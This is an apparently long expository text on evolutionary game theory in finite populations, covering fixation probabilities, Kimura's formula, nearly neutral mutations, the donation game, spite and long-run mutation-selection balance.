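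Starting each population of ten with five cooperators and five defectors helps only a little. Defectors then take over in 51.2% of populations, and the experimenter needs about 12,700 populations to distinguish this from 50%.

When a population starts evenly split, neither type has a lead, so the results show how often the advantage decides the winner. With r = 1.01, defectors win 51.2% of these contests at N = 10, 62.2% at N = 100 and 99.3% at N = 1,000. Suppose we repeat each contest with the same coin tosses but replace every push with an extra fair toss. A push never harms defectors, so the two versions can differ only when defectors win with the pushes and lose without them. This happens in 1.2% of contests at N = 10. At N = 1,000 it happens in 49.3%, which is nearly every contest that defectors would lose without the pushes.

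Calling the defectors' advantage "irrelevant" in a small population means that it seldom decides the outcome, not that it is absent or sometimes favours cooperators. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, note that with constant fitness, the fitter type is favoured for every N of at least 2, whether its fixation probability is compared with 1/N or with that of the other type.

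In games where fitness depends on who else is present, the comparison with 1/N has more possible results. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* distinguishes four:

- Selection favours cooperation if ρ_C is above 1/N and ρ_D is below it.
- Selection favours defection if ρ_D is above 1/N and ρ_C is below it.
- The population is unstable if both are above 1/N, because each type can readily displace the other.
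- The population is bistable if both are below 1/N, because whichever type is established tends to stay.

With a constant advantage, selection favours defection at every N, but this only means that a single defector's fixation probability is above 1/N and a single cooperator's is below it. With a 1% advantage, this is true in a population of ten and in a population of a million. Yet chance decides nearly every contest in the population of ten, and in the population of a million it decides almost none of those that start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

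### Kimura's formula

Geneticists worked out how selection and chance interact long before game theorists did. R. A. Fisher analyzed the problem mathematically in 1922, and J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright soon added results. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a general formula that includes the earlier results as special cases.

Kimura's method, the diffusion approximation, treats the fraction of the population that carries a gene as a quantity that changes smoothly. Let x be that fraction, and let u(x) be the probability that the gene eventually takes over. Over a short time, x changes by a random amount with mean M and variance V. The fixation probability now must equal the average of the fixation probabilities after the change. For small changes, this requirement becomes

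M × u′(x) + (V/2) × u″(x) = 0,

where u′ is the slope of the curve u and u″ measures how much it bends. The curve must also satisfy u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If M is zero, the curve is a straight line, and the gene's chance of fixation equals its current share, as in the neutral benchmark. Selection bends the line. The solution for a gene that starts with a share p is

u(p) = ∫₀ᵖ G(x) dx / ∫₀¹ G(x) dx, with G(x) = exp(−∫ (2M/V) dx).

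For defectors with a small constant advantage in the Moran process, the mean change in one step is M = s × x(1 − x)/N and the variance is V = 2x(1 − x)/N². The factor x(1 − x) cancels, and 2M/V is simply Ns, whatever the mixture. The formula then gives

u(p) = (1 − e^(−Nsp))/(1 − e^(−Ns)).

A single defector has an initial frequency p of 1/N. At N = 10 and s = 0.01, the diffusion approximation gives a fixation probability of 0.10456, and the exact Moran formula gives 0.10454. The product Ns is the ratio of systematic to random change.

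Kimura's own version has 4Ns in place of Ns because each organism in his model carries two copies of every gene, and because Wright's rule of reproduction produces half as much drift per generation as Moran's. Geneticists compare such cases using the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. In Kimura's model, a new mutation with a small advantage s has a fixation probability of about 2s/(1 − e^(−4Ns)). This becomes 2s in a very large population, as Haldane found in 1927, and 1/(2N) for a neutral mutation.

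Kimura also repeats Robertson's observation that, when Ns is small, the total effect of selection on a gene's chance of fixation is a fixed multiple of its effect in the first generation. The multiple is 2N in Kimura's model and N/2 in the Moran process, if a generation is N steps. In a Moran population of ten, the advantage therefore has the same total effect as five generations of selection would if the initial mixture never changed. After that, drift has in effect removed the variation that selection needs.

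### Nearly neutral mutations

Kimura later proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution, according to which most genetic changes that spread through a species do so by chance because they make no difference to fitness. Tomoko Ohta extended it to slightly harmful mutations in a 1973 paper in *Nature* (Sridhar 2020, introduction to the interview *Revisiting Ohta 1973*). Her extension became known as the nearly neutral theory.

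A slightly harmful mutation can spread by chance in a small population, while selection removes it in a large one. The same applies to a cooperator whose fitness is 1% below everyone else's. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives rough limits based on the effective population size Ne and the fitness difference s. If the magnitude of Ne × s is far above 10, selection determines what happens to a mutation. If it is far below 1, the mutation behaves as if it were neutral. The theory therefore predicts that species with a smaller effective size accumulate more harmful changes. The same paper reports more radical changes to proteins throughout the genomes of endosymbionts, bacteria that live inside host cells.

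More recent work uses a narrower definition. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* counts a mutation as nearly neutral if its selection coefficient, scaled by the effective population size, is between −1 and 1. In the table above, a type at either end of a range like this is still 58% more or 42% less likely to reach fixation than a neutral one, so some "nearly neutral" mutations have a considerable effect on the chance of fixation.

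The mammal study also shows how much the limit changes with population size. Its estimates of effective size range from about 56,000 for cattle in Iran to about 450,000 for a wild sheep, an eightfold difference. A fitness difference of about one in a hundred thousand would be close to the limit for the cattle and above it for the sheep.

### Weak selection in a large population

Theorists often simplify their formulas by assuming weak selection and a large population. Sample and Allen show that the result depends on which assumption is applied first, and constant fitness is their opening example. If s goes to zero before N goes to infinity, a lone defector's fixation probability is approximately 1/N + s/2. In the opposite order, it is approximately s. For a lone cooperator, the two approximations are 1/N − s/2 and zero.

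These limits correspond to the two ends of the Ns scale. When s shrinks first, Ns goes to zero, and the population behaves like a small one however large N eventually becomes. When N grows first, Ns goes to infinity and selection dominates. The exact values for a 1% advantage show where each approximation works:

| N | Exact ρ_D | Selection weak first: 1/N + s/2 | Population large first: s |
|---|---|---|---|
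| 10 | 0.1045 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0157 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

A formula labelled "weak selection" may be badly wrong for a population of N = 1,000 with an advantage of s = 1%. The label normally refers to the limit in which s shrinks before N grows, and the formula then requires Ns to be small as well as s. Here Ns is 10.

With constant fitness, the order of the limits changes the size of the fixation probability but not which type selection favours. Sample and Allen find that in games where fitness depends on the population's composition, the order can also change whether a strategy does better than a neutral type, though not which of two strategies has the higher fixation probability.

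Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, treat the cases between the two orders by letting the advantage shrink as the population grows, with s = 1/N^α. If α is 1, Ns stays at 1 and selection and drift both matter, which is the balanced regime. If α is below 1, Ns grows with N and the regime is selection-driven. With α = 1/2, for example, the advantage is 10% in a population of 100 (Ns = 10) and 1% in a population of 10,000 (Ns = 100), so selection becomes more decisive even though the advantage is smaller. If α is above 1, Ns shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the regime is quasi-neutral.

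The replicator equation, which leaves out chance, is a good approximation only in the selection-driven regime. Chalub and Souza show that in this regime, when fitness is constant, the fitter type almost always takes over unless it is very rare at the start.

### More than two types

The approximation for a small advantage also works when several types compete. Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, start from the neutral case, in which each type's fixation probability is its initial share, and calculate the first correction that selection makes. For constant fitness the result is

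φᵢ ≈ xᵢ + (N × xᵢ/2) × (sᵢ − s̄),

where xᵢ is the initial share of type i, sᵢ is its advantage over a common reference, and s̄ is the average advantage in the initial population. For one defector among N − 1 cooperators, s̄ is s/N, and the formula reduces to the approximation 1/N + s(N − 1)/(2N).

Braga and colleagues tested the formula with 100,000 simulated runs for each setting, using 100 individuals divided equally among four types. They set the advantages of three types at 0.5%, −0.5% and −1% and varied the fourth. When the fourth type's advantage is zero, the formula gives it a fixation probability of 28.1% and gives the others 34.4%, 21.9% and 15.6%, respectively. The simulations agreed closely with the formula, even when the fourth type's advantage was larger than the formula strictly allows.

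With only two types, the less fit one always has a lower than neutral chance of fixation. With three or more, a type has a better than neutral chance whenever its fitness is above the initial average, even if some of its competitors are fitter. For example, one cooperator among nine defectors that are 1% fitter has a 9.55% chance. If a third type, 2% less fit than the cooperator, replaces five of the defectors, the average fitness falls below the cooperator's, and the cooperator's chance rises to 10.3%, slightly above the neutral 10%. The four remaining defectors are still fitter and have a 10.8% chance each.

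## When the prisoner's dilemma gives defectors a constant advantage

The fixation formula uses a defector's relative fitness, r, which in a game depends on payoffs. It is constant if defectors' payoff exceeds cooperators' by the same amount however many cooperators there are, and if the rule that converts payoffs into fitness turns this constant difference into a constant fitness ratio. The donation game meets the first condition, but the payoff difference is larger when the population size, N, is smaller. This partly offsets the effect of fixation taking fewer steps in a smaller population.

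### Equal gains from switching

Subtracting a cooperator's average payoff in the donation game, b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c, from a defector's, bi/(N − 1), gives

**defectors' payoff lead = c + b/(N − 1).**

The number of cooperators, i, cancels out, so with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector in a population of five earns 1.75 more than a cooperator whether there is one cooperator or four.

The cancellation happens because a player who defects instead of cooperating saves c whatever the other player does. Game theorists call this property equal gains from switching. In any two-player game with two strategies, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game has equal gains from switching if T − R = P − S.

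Every prisoner's dilemma with this property is a donation game with the same amount added to all four payoffs. The cost c is T − R, the benefit b is T − P, and the added amount is P. For example, the payoffs R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2 come from a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 when 2 is added to each payoff.

In many prisoner's dilemmas, the defectors' advantage is not constant. In the game that Nowak and colleagues use, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator but only 1 more against a defector. In a population of five, defectors' average payoff exceeds cooperators' by 2 when there is one cooperator and by 2.75 when there are four, so no single value of r describes the game.

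### From payoffs to fitness

A constant payoff lead does not guarantee a constant r. Suppose that fitness is 1 + β × payoff, the linear rule from the first section. When there are more cooperators, everyone earns more, and the same lead is then a smaller fraction of a cooperator's fitness. Exponential fitness, e^(β × payoff), avoids this problem because dividing one exponential by another leaves only the difference between the payoffs:

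**r = exp(β[c + b/(N − 1)]).**

The table compares the two rules in a population of five with b = 3 and c = 1:

| Cooperators | r, linear, β = 0.1 | r, exponential, β = 0.1 | r, linear, β = 0.01 | r, exponential, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.194 | 1.191 | 1.0177 | 1.0177 |
| 2 | 1.179 | 1.191 | 1.0175 | 1.0177 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.191 | 1.0174 | 1.0177 |
| 4 | 1.156 | 1.191 | 1.0173 | 1.0177 |

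With linear fitness, r is only roughly constant, and the approximation improves as selection weakens. Even at β = 0.1, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is 0.140 under the linear rule, close to the 0.137 under the exponential one.

The exponential rule has two other advantages. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change r, as it does under the linear rule. The exponential rule also works for any positive β. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) explains that fitness must stay positive, which limits β under the linear rule if some payoffs are negative. In the donation game, a lone cooperator earns −c, so the linear rule requires β to be below 1/c.

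Imitation can produce exactly the same r. In one common model, a randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model, and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff))).

This is the Fermi function from statistical physics. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 1/2. If β is 0.1 and the defectors' lead is 1.75, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.544, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.456. In a meeting between the two, each is equally likely to be the one who looks, so defectors gain a player 0.544/0.456 = 1.191 times as often as they lose one, the same ratio as under exponential fitness.

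This is exact, because the Fermi function at x divided by its value at −x is e^(βx). The fixation formula therefore holds at every selection intensity, as Traulsen and Hauert show, although individuals hardly ever copy someone who has a lower payoff when β is very large.

Defectors in the donation game have a constant advantage even without this particular curve. If the chance of copying depends only on the payoff difference, and that difference is the same in every state, then so is the ratio of gains to losses, r. The curve affects only the size of r. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) considers an unusual curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x³)), where x is β times the payoff difference. For a lead of 1.75 and β = 0.1, the formula still applies, but r is 1.005 instead of 1.191, which reduces the defectors' advantage from 19% to 0.5%.

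Wu and colleagues also compare these rules for games in general. When selection is weak, nearly all of them give the same fixation probability after β is adjusted, because to a first approximation only the slope of the curve at zero matters. The unusual curve is an exception because its slope there is zero. To a second approximation, the ordinary imitation rules still agree, but Moran processes with different fitness functions do not, because their fixation probabilities then depend on how the fitness function bends and on the payoffs themselves, not just their differences.

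### Averaged and accumulated payoffs

The calculations so far use average payoffs, which suit a population where the number of encounters per individual doesn't depend much on population size. If everybody meets everybody else and payoffs add up, each individual has N − 1 encounters, so the defectors' advantage is multiplied by N − 1 and becomes (N − 1)c + b.

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use accumulated payoffs with the Fermi function. Their prisoner's dilemma has R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, in a population of 20 with β = 0.01. The lead is 19 × 1 + 2 = 21, so r = e^0.21. The results differ greatly from those for average payoffs with the same β:

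| | Average payoffs | Accumulated payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors' payoff lead | 1.105 | 21 |
| r | 1.011 | 1.234 |
| Lone cooperator, ρ_C | 0.0449 | 0.0036 |
| Lone defector, ρ_D | 0.0554 | 0.192 |
| Takeover by ten cooperators out of 20 | 47% | 11% |

A single neutral mutant has a fixation probability of 0.05. A lone cooperator's probability is 90% of that if payoffs are averaged and 7% of it if they accumulate. Traulsen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each starting number of cooperators, and the results matched the formula very well.

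The effect of a given selection intensity β therefore depends on whether payoffs are averaged or accumulated. With accumulated payoffs, the exponent in ρ_C/ρ_D grows roughly with N² instead of N. In this game with β = 0.01, a cooperator's fixation probability falls to 37% of a defector's at N = 99 if payoffs are averaged, but at about N = 10 if they accumulate. The rest of this section uses average payoffs unless it says otherwise.

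### Why helping a rival is costly

The defectors' payoff lead includes c because only cooperators bear that cost. It also includes b/(N − 1) because a cooperator gives away a benefit b, shared on average among the N − 1 other individuals, and it competes with those same individuals to reproduce. Each of them gains b/(N − 1) on average, which puts the cooperator further behind.

A cooperator's gift is divided among the rest of the population, so each rival receives very little of it in a large population and all of it in a population of two. With a benefit b = 3 and a cost c = 1, the defectors' payoff advantage is 1.06 in a population of 50, 1.75 in a population of five and 4 in a population of two.

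The effect on fixation follows from the identity ρ_C/ρ_D = r^(−(N − 1)). Substituting the expression for r gives

ρ_C/ρ_D = exp(−β(N − 1)[c + b/(N − 1)]),

and multiplying out the bracket gives

**ρ_C/ρ_D = exp(−β[(N − 1)c + b]).**

The cost contributes (N − 1)c to the exponent, which shrinks as the population gets smaller. The benefit contributes b at every N, because a smaller population shortens the contest but increases each rival's share of the gift in the same proportion.

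The table gives the results for b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1. The last column leaves out the b term. Leaving it out would be correct if the benefit went to outsiders who do not compete with the cooperator, or if each cooperator received an equal share of its own gift.

| N | r | ρ_C | ρ_D | ρ_C/ρ_D | ρ_C/ρ_D without the b term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.492 | 0.401 | 0.599 | 0.670 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 1.191 | 0.137 | 0.275 | 0.497 | 0.670 |
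| 50 | 1.112 | 0.00056 | 0.101 | 0.0055 | 0.0074 |

The b term multiplies the ratio by e^(−0.3), or 0.74, at all three sizes. It accounts for three quarters of the exponent in a population of two but only 6% in a population of 50, where the cost alone makes a cooperator's takeover very unlikely.

Shrinking the population still helps cooperators relative to defectors, raising the ratio from 0.0055 to 0.670 at N = 2, the smallest population in which a contest is possible. The ratio's maximum is therefore e^(−β(b + c)), and the defectors' advantage becomes negligible in a small population only if βb is small as well as β(N − 1)c. This adds a condition to the rule that Ns must be well below 1, because s now depends on N. With β = 0.01 and the same b and c, the ratio is 0.96 at N = 2 and 0.93 at N = 5, so chance almost entirely determines which type fixes. With β = 0.1 and b = 20, a lone cooperator's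 probability of fixing is at most about 12% of a lone defector's, however small the population.

A larger b therefore hurts a cooperator's prospects in this model. It raises payoffs in an all-cooperator population, but it also increases the benefit a cooperator gives its rivals.

Gerstung, Nakhoul and Beerenwinkel (2011), in *Evolutionary Games with Affine Fitness Functions*, model the competition between tumour cells and normal cells as a game plus a constant fitness bonus for one type. For the donation game, they state that selection favours cooperators if their bonus exceeds c − b/(N − 1), and they infer that cooperators do better in small populations. But the b term has the wrong sign. Their general condition gives c + b/(N − 1) for this game, so the bonus that cooperators need grows as the population shrinks.

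### Free and profitable help

The b term remains when the cost of helping is zero. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which a player earns 3 if its partner plays A and 1 if its partner plays B, whatever the player does. Playing A therefore raises the partner's payoff by 2 without changing the player's own. In an infinite population the two strategies do equally well. In a population of any finite size N, a lone A-player takes over with probability 1/(2N), half the neutral chance, and a lone B-player with probability 3/(2N).

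Taylor and colleagues set fitness equal to a player's total payoff, with no background term, which makes the result easy to derive. When there are i A-players, a B-player meets all of them and an A-player meets the other i − 1, so the B-player earns what an A-player would earn if there were i + 1 A-players. The ratio ρ_A/ρ_B is the product, over all mixed states, of an A-player's fitness divided by a B-player's. The B-player's fitness in each state cancels with the A-player's fitness in the next, which leaves the fitness of a lone A-player, N − 1, divided by that of an A-player in a population of only A-players, 3(N − 1). The ratio is therefore 1/3.

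The same thing happens with exponential fitness. If c = 0, then ρ_C/ρ_D = e^(−βb), which does not contain N.

In this example, the helper's chance of takeover is a third of the non-helper's in a population of ten and in a population of a million. The fitness difference in any one step shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, but a takeover in a larger population requires a larger surplus of gains over losses, and the two effects cancel exactly. Taylor and colleagues describe harm to rivals as irrelevant in large populations and decisive in small ones, which is true of the fitness difference per step but not of the relative chances of takeover here. If helping also changes the helper's own payoff, the effect of that change outgrows the b term as N rises.

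In another of their examples, helping is profitable. A player who chooses A instead of B earns 0.07 more, and its partner earns 1 more:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A-player receives** | 2.07 | 1.07 |
| **B-player receives** | 2 | 1 |

Any player would do better to choose A, whatever its partner does, and an infinite population would move to all-A. Yet selection favours B in every population of 15 or fewer players, and A in every larger one. The cost of helping is −0.07 and the benefit is 1, so in a population of N players the average payoff of B-players exceeds that of A-players by 1/(N − 1) − 0.07. This difference is 0.0014 at N = 15 and −0.0033 at N = 16. In a population of five, a lone A-player is 61% as likely to take over as a lone B-player.

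If choosing A earned the player 0.1 more instead of 0.07, the lead would be zero at N = 11. A- and B-players would then have the same fitness in every mixture, so there would be no selection and both fixation probabilities would be 1/11.

### Spite or selfishness

In the last example, a B-player gives up 0.07 to deny its partner 1. In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* (1970), W. D. Hamilton asked whether an animal would ever harm itself in order to harm another more, and proposed calling such behaviour spite.

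Hamilton's theory of social evolution also gives the defectors' payoff advantage. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour if RB − C is positive, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their genetic relatedness, measured against the average of a reference population. If that population is the whole group of N, including the actor, the actor's relatedness to its members must average zero. The actor's relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to each of the others must be −1/(N − 1). For a cooperator, RB − C is therefore −c − b/(N − 1), the negative of the defectors' payoff advantage.

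Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the game-theoretic concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations. Selection protects such a strategy against rare alternatives once everybody uses it. Schaffer found that a player with such a strategy acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs, and that the second tendency becomes stronger as the population gets smaller. Taylor and colleagues cite Hamilton's work for the same idea and observe that it is clearest with only two players, when all that matters is one player's payoff relative to the other's.

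Other models show the same dependence on population size. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* studies strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that always earn more than their direct co-player. These strategies should spread in a population of two, but each can remain stable only below some critical population size. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Under strong selection, spiteful strategies are less common in the long run in larger populations.

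In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue that this behaviour is selfish rather than spiteful. They reserve the word "spite" for behaviour that reduces the actor's own lifetime fitness, counted as the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood. An animal that harms others at random may lay fewer eggs as a result, but it also faces less competition, so more of its offspring survive. In their account, spite requires an animal to direct the harm at individuals less closely related to it than those who benefit from the reduced competition.

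The disagreement is about how to divide the effects. The negative relatedness of −1/(N − 1) arises because the calculation counts the actor among those who benefit from reduced competition, so it treats part of the actor's own gain as an effect on relatives. Patel and colleagues show that both ways of counting give the same direction of selection. They also re-examine an older model of animals that hold larger territories than they need. Both methods predict a territory size inversely proportional to the population size, but only theirs classifies the territories as selfish.

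By the same standard, a B-player in Taylor and colleagues' example is selfish in a population of 15 or fewer. It loses 0.07 in payoff but gains in expected reproduction, because reproduction in a population of fixed size depends on payoff relative to the others.

### When the advantage changes with the mixture

The results above depend on equal gains from switching. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma is enough to remove that property. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose it competes with a strategy that always defects, in a ten-round game with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector exploits the tit-for-tat player in the first round and both defect after that, so the tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defector earns 14.

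A tit-for-tat player therefore earns 1 less than a defector against defectors, but 16 more against other tit-for-tat players. Its average payoff exceeds a defector's by

(17i − 20 − N)/(N − 1),

where i is the number of tit-for-tat players. This is negative when i = 1, at every population size. In a population of 20 it becomes positive with the third tit-for-tat player, but in a population of 1,000 it only does so with the 61st.

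Nowak and colleagues found that the chance of a takeover by a single tit-for-tat player, relative to the neutral benchmark, first rises and then falls as N grows. With exponential fitness and β = 0.1, the ten-round game gives:

| Population size N | Lone tit-for-tat player's chance, relative to 1/N |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 2.69 |
| 130 | 4.47 |
| 500 | 2.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 |

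In very small populations, a tit-for-tat player gives too much to a competitor by cooperating in the first round. In very large ones, too many tit-for-tat players must accumulate by luck before selection favors the strategy. In populations of intermediate size, a few lucky steps are enough to reach that point. The optimal population size here is about 130 to 140.

For large populations and weak selection, Nowak and colleagues give a criterion called the one-third law. It applies to games in which each strategy is the best reply to itself, so a strategy does better than its rival only when its share of the population is above a threshold. If that threshold is below one third, a single individual using the strategy has a fixation probability above 1/N. The fraction is one third because an invader meets its own type in about one third of its encounters, averaged over the whole course of an invasion.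 For tit-for-tat the threshold is 1/17 with ten rounds and exactly 1/3 with three, so the game must last more than three rounds for tit-for-tat to meet the criterion.

In games like this, unlike in the constant case, the fitness of the first individual does not determine whether selection favours its takeover. A lone tit-for-tat player is always less fit than the defectors around it, yet its chance of fixation can be more than four times that of a neutral mutant. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* shows that at any finite population size there are biologically sensible cases in which selection opposes a new type when it first appears but favours its fixation.

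Comparing the two fixation probabilities is also less informative without equal gains from switching. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) points out that with equal gains and weak selection, if the two probabilities differ, the higher is above 1/N and the lower is below it. Without equal gains, both can be on the same side of 1/N. In a game used by Wu and colleagues, two A-players earn 4 each, two B-players earn 5 each, and a mixed pair earns 1 each. In a population of 100 with β = 0.001, a lone A-player has 92% of the neutral fixation probability and a lone B-player has 97%, so selection opposes both takeovers even though B's is more likely.

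The fixation formula also needs replacing when r varies, because its exact sum usually has no short form. The 2006 paper by Traulsen and colleagues replaces the sum with an integral for imitation with the Fermi function. The resulting approximation works at any selection intensity, and its error shrinks as 1/N².

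## The long run when new strategies appear rarely

Without mutation, a population that reaches all-C or all-D stays there. But a copy may differ from its original, and people sometimes try a new strategy. If such changes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in one of the two uniform states and occasionally switches to the other. The fixation probabilities then determine the share of time it spends in each.

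### Switching between all-C and all-D

Suppose each copy in the Moran process has a small probability μ of carrying the strategy its parent doesn't have. In an all-C population, a defector then appears with probability μ at each step and takes over with probability ρ_D, so the population leaves all-C with probability μρ_D per step. Similarly, it leaves all-D with probability μρ_C per step.

With N = 10, r = 1.1 and μ = 0.0001, a new defector appears in an all-C population once every 10,000 steps on average, and about one in 6.8 takes over, so a spell of all-C lasts about 67,600 steps. New cooperators appear just as often in an all-D population, but only about one in 15.9 takes over, so a spell of all-D lasts about 159,400 steps. The population is therefore all-C about 30% of the time.

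In general, let π_C be the share of time that the population spends in all-C. Switches in the two directions alternate, so over a long period they must be equally frequent:

π_C × μρ_D = (1 − π_C) × μρ_C.

The mutation probability appears on both sides and cancels, because an all-C population produces new defectors at the same rate as an all-D population produces new cooperators. What remains is ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D), and since ρ_D is r^(N − 1) times as large as ρ_C,

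**π_C = ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) = 1/(1 + r^(N − 1)).**

For r = 1.1 this gives:

| Population size N | Share of time all-C |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.476 |
| 5 | 0.406 |
| 10 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.00008 |

When defectors have a 10% fitness advantage, a population of five is all-C about 40% of the time, and a population of 100 about 0.008% of the time. The share is below one half at every population size N. For a small advantage s, it is roughly 1/2 − s(N − 1)/4, so a population of ten is all-C 47.8% of the time when the advantage is 1%.

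In the donation game with exponential fitness, the long-run share of cooperators is 1/(1 + exp(β[(N − 1)c + b])). The b term reflects the harm a cooperator does itself by helping its rivals. With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the share is 40% at N = 2, 33% at N = 5 and 0.5% at N = 50.

### When one strategy appears more often than the other

The mutation probability cancels only if it is the same in both directions. If new cooperators appear in an all-D population m times as often as new defectors appear in an all-C population, the odds of finding the population in all-C rather than all-D become

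π_C/(1 − π_C) = m × r^(−(N − 1)).

Cooperation therefore prevails in the long run if m is greater than r^(N − 1). The table shows this break-even value for r = 1.1, and cooperators' share of the time if m is 3:

| N | Value of m at which the shares are equal | Share of time all-C if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 12,500 | 0.0002 |

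A modest tendency to try cooperation outweighs a 10% fitness disadvantage in a group of ten, but makes almost no difference in a population of 100.

*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) gives an example with three strategies, each of which is the best reply to itself. A population of 10 spends 72%, 6% and 22% of its time on the three. If players of the second strategy become 100 times less likely to abandon it by mistake, its share rises from 6% to 87%. In a population of 50, the same change raises the share only from almost nothing to 0.4%.

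### Population size as an inverse temperature

The odds of all-C against all-D can be written as e^(−(N − 1) ln r), which has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics. In that distribution, a system at temperature T, measured in units of energy, is in a state of energy E with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Here minus the logarithm of fitness corresponds to energy, and N − 1 corresponds to 1/T. Sella and Hirsh (2005) showed in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that this analogy is mathematically precise for a family of evolutionary models.

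A small population resembles a hot physical system, which jumps between states almost regardless of their energy, whereas a cold system settles in the state with the lowest energy. With r = 1.1, all-D has an "energy" 0.095 lower than all-C. At N = 5 the temperature is 1/4, so this gap is only 0.38 times the temperature. At N = 100 the gap is 9.4 times the temperature.

Sella and Hirsh also found that advantageous and harmful takeovers are equally frequent in the long run, which contradicts a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory. With two strategies, this is because advantageous takeovers by defectors must alternate with harmful takeovers by cooperators. Selection makes the spells of all-D longer, but it doesn't make takeovers by defectors more frequent than those by cooperators.

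Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, worked out which models have long-run odds of this form, without assuming weak selection. Take three types, where the second is r₁ times as fit as the first and the third is r₂ times as fit as the second. If substitutions in the two directions between every pair of types are equally frequent in the long run, a property called reversibility, the odds of the third type against the first must equal the product of the odds for the two smaller steps. Writing ψ(r) for the ratio of the two fixation probabilities gives ψ(r₁)ψ(r₂) = ψ(r₁r₂), and the only solutions are powers, r^ν. The exponent ν is 2N times the slope of the fixation probability at r = 1. In the Moran process that slope is (N − 1)/(2N), so ν is N − 1.

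In this formula, the effect of unequal mutation rates is a separate factor, the distribution that mutation and drift would produce without selection. Manhart and colleagues compare this factor to entropy, which measures how many arrangements a physical state has. Suppose nine genes make their carriers cooperate, one makes them defect, and each mutates into every other equally often. Without selection, the population would cooperate 90% of the time. With r = 1.1 and N = 10, it would still cooperate 79% of the time. Sella and Hirsh's "free fitness", modelled on free energy in physics, combines selection and the mutation factor in one quantity. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* applies the same reasoning to proteins and treats mutation bias as a "mutational entropy".

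*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* accepts the analogy between energy and the logarithm of fitness but finds the one between population size and inverse temperature less well justified. The distribution depends only on the product of population size and a second parameter, so population size can stand in for inverse temperature only if the environment is fixed. In the donation game, for example, the exponent is β[(N − 1)c + b], so doubling the selection intensity β also lowers the temperature. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, interpret β itself as an inverse temperature. The objection is about which quantity to call temperature and does not affect the long-run shares.

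The long-run shares depend only on the ratio of the fixation probabilities, so two populations can have the same shares even if every kind of mutant takes over less often in one than in the other. Sharma, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution*, give an example in which individuals die at random and their neighbours compete to fill the gap. On a ring, both fitter and less fit mutants take over less often than in a well-mixed population under the same rule, but the ratio and the long-run shares are identical.

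### How rare mutation must be

The calculation above treats the population as if it jumped directly from one uniform state to the other. Fudenberg and Imhof proved that this is valid in the limit of rare mutation, for any finite number of strategies and any imitation process in which, without mutation, uniform states are permanent and mixed states are temporary. They use a Markov chain that moves only between uniform states. Its rate of moving from one to another is the rate at which a single mutant of the new strategy appears, multiplied by that mutant's chance of taking over. As the mutation rate goes to zero, the long-run share of time the population spends in each uniform state approaches the chain's. The result requires the chain to have only one set of long-run shares, which is the case if a single mutant of any type can take over from any other type.

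The proof uses only the times when the population is uniform. Leaving out the mixed states has little effect, because the share of time the population spends in them shrinks in proportion to the mutation rate. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives a different proof and extends the theorem to a wider class of processes.

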